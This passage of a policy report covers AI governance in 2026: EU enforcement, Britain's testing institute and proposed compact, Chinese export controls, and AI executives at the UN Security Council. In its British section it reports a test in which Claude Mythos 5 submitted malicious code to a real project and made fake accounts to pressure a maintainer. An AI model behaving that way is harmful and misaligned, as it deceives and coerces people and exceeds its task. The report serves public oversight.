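The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to assess four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must write a safety framework and give the Commission a report on each covered model around the time of its release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way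 that it complies.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and ask for access to the model or its source code. It can also restrict a model, order the company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $67 billion and its maximum fine about $2 billion. That is small next to the $131 billion the company held, so losing the European market would probably worry it more.

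Constantin points out that the Commission's evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market. European officials therefore had no formal check on Astra before its release. The Act also largely does not regulate research before release, so a company could use a powerful model to build its successor for months before the Commission could test either. Under the duty to notify, the Commission should at least learn early of a very large training run if the company plans to sell the model in Europe.

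### Britain's access and the "Manchester Compact"

In November 2023, Britain set up the first government institute for testing frontier AI, now called the AI Security Institute. It has tested models from the leading American companies, several of them before release. It needs their consent because no British law requires a developer to hand over a model.

Voluntary access has still produced findings that are uncomfortable for the companies that grant it. In October 2026 the institute published an investigation of a test it had run in July. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The British public learned far more from this test than Americans have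 learned from their government's review of Astra, but a company that disliked such publicity could refuse access to its next model.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not yet passed them. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba are all working towards some version of self-improving AI, so his warning applies fairly directly to their plans.

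Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reports that he wants international principles before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September.

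There is a case for this order because Google DeepMind is the only leading frontier developer with its main base in Britain, and a strict British law might only lead companies to release models there later. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia. Britain could already require companies to give its institute the access it depends on, without waiting for those countries.

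### China's plans and its draft export controls

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. The phrase can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, so its use is weak evidence of a national project to build AGI. Beijing's city government used the same phrase a month later in measures to support computing, data and research for large models.

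China's most concrete national targets concern adoption. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government wants AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Companies can help meet these targets with today's models. DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI fits the government's wish for technological independence, but AGI is still mainly the company's own goal.

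China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, also covers loss of control, including the possibility that AI copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from people. But the framework is guidance, and the binding rules that companies must follow before they release a chatbot to the public deal mostly with content.

In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers installing a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licences. According to ChinaTalk, exporters have to register in advance until the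 final list takes effect.

The Chinese draft is narrower than the American action in June. It would let foreigners keep using a Chinese model on the company's servers, while the US government cut off foreign use of Fable altogether. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the controls would also help keep valuable technology in China. Both governments wanted more say over who could use their companies' models, though neither was trying to stop those companies from building AGI.

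### The companies at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency of the United Nations Security Council that month, invited four guests to speak about AI and international security. They were Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that he asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them. He also said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei wanted common tests for misuse and loss of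 control, a way to verify what models can do, and an agreement that nobody should let AI build biological weapons (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

Neither man offered to give up the goal of building such systems. Both companies had released new models in the week before the meeting, after publicly calling for frontier development to be paced. Bengio went further and called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing would let a government refuse permission, whereas from standards and incident reports it would mostly learn what had already happened.

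The permanent members of the Council disagreed about who should control AI:

- **France.** Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. He wanted common rules within the UN and development no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks.
- **United Kingdom.** Foreign secretary Ed Miliband said of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."
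- **United States.** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance.
- **China.** Ambassador Fu Cong promoted open-source models and warned against technology blocs and "digital hegemony".
- **Russia.** Its deputy ambassador, as Xinhua reports, agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide how, with any talks held between governments and by consensus.

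The American position predated Altman's speech. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, and Kratsios had made much the same argument to the Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. As a permanent member, the United States can veto any binding resolution. The two chief executives were asking the Council for rules that their own government had already refused to accept. Six days later, both their companies signed Trump's accord.
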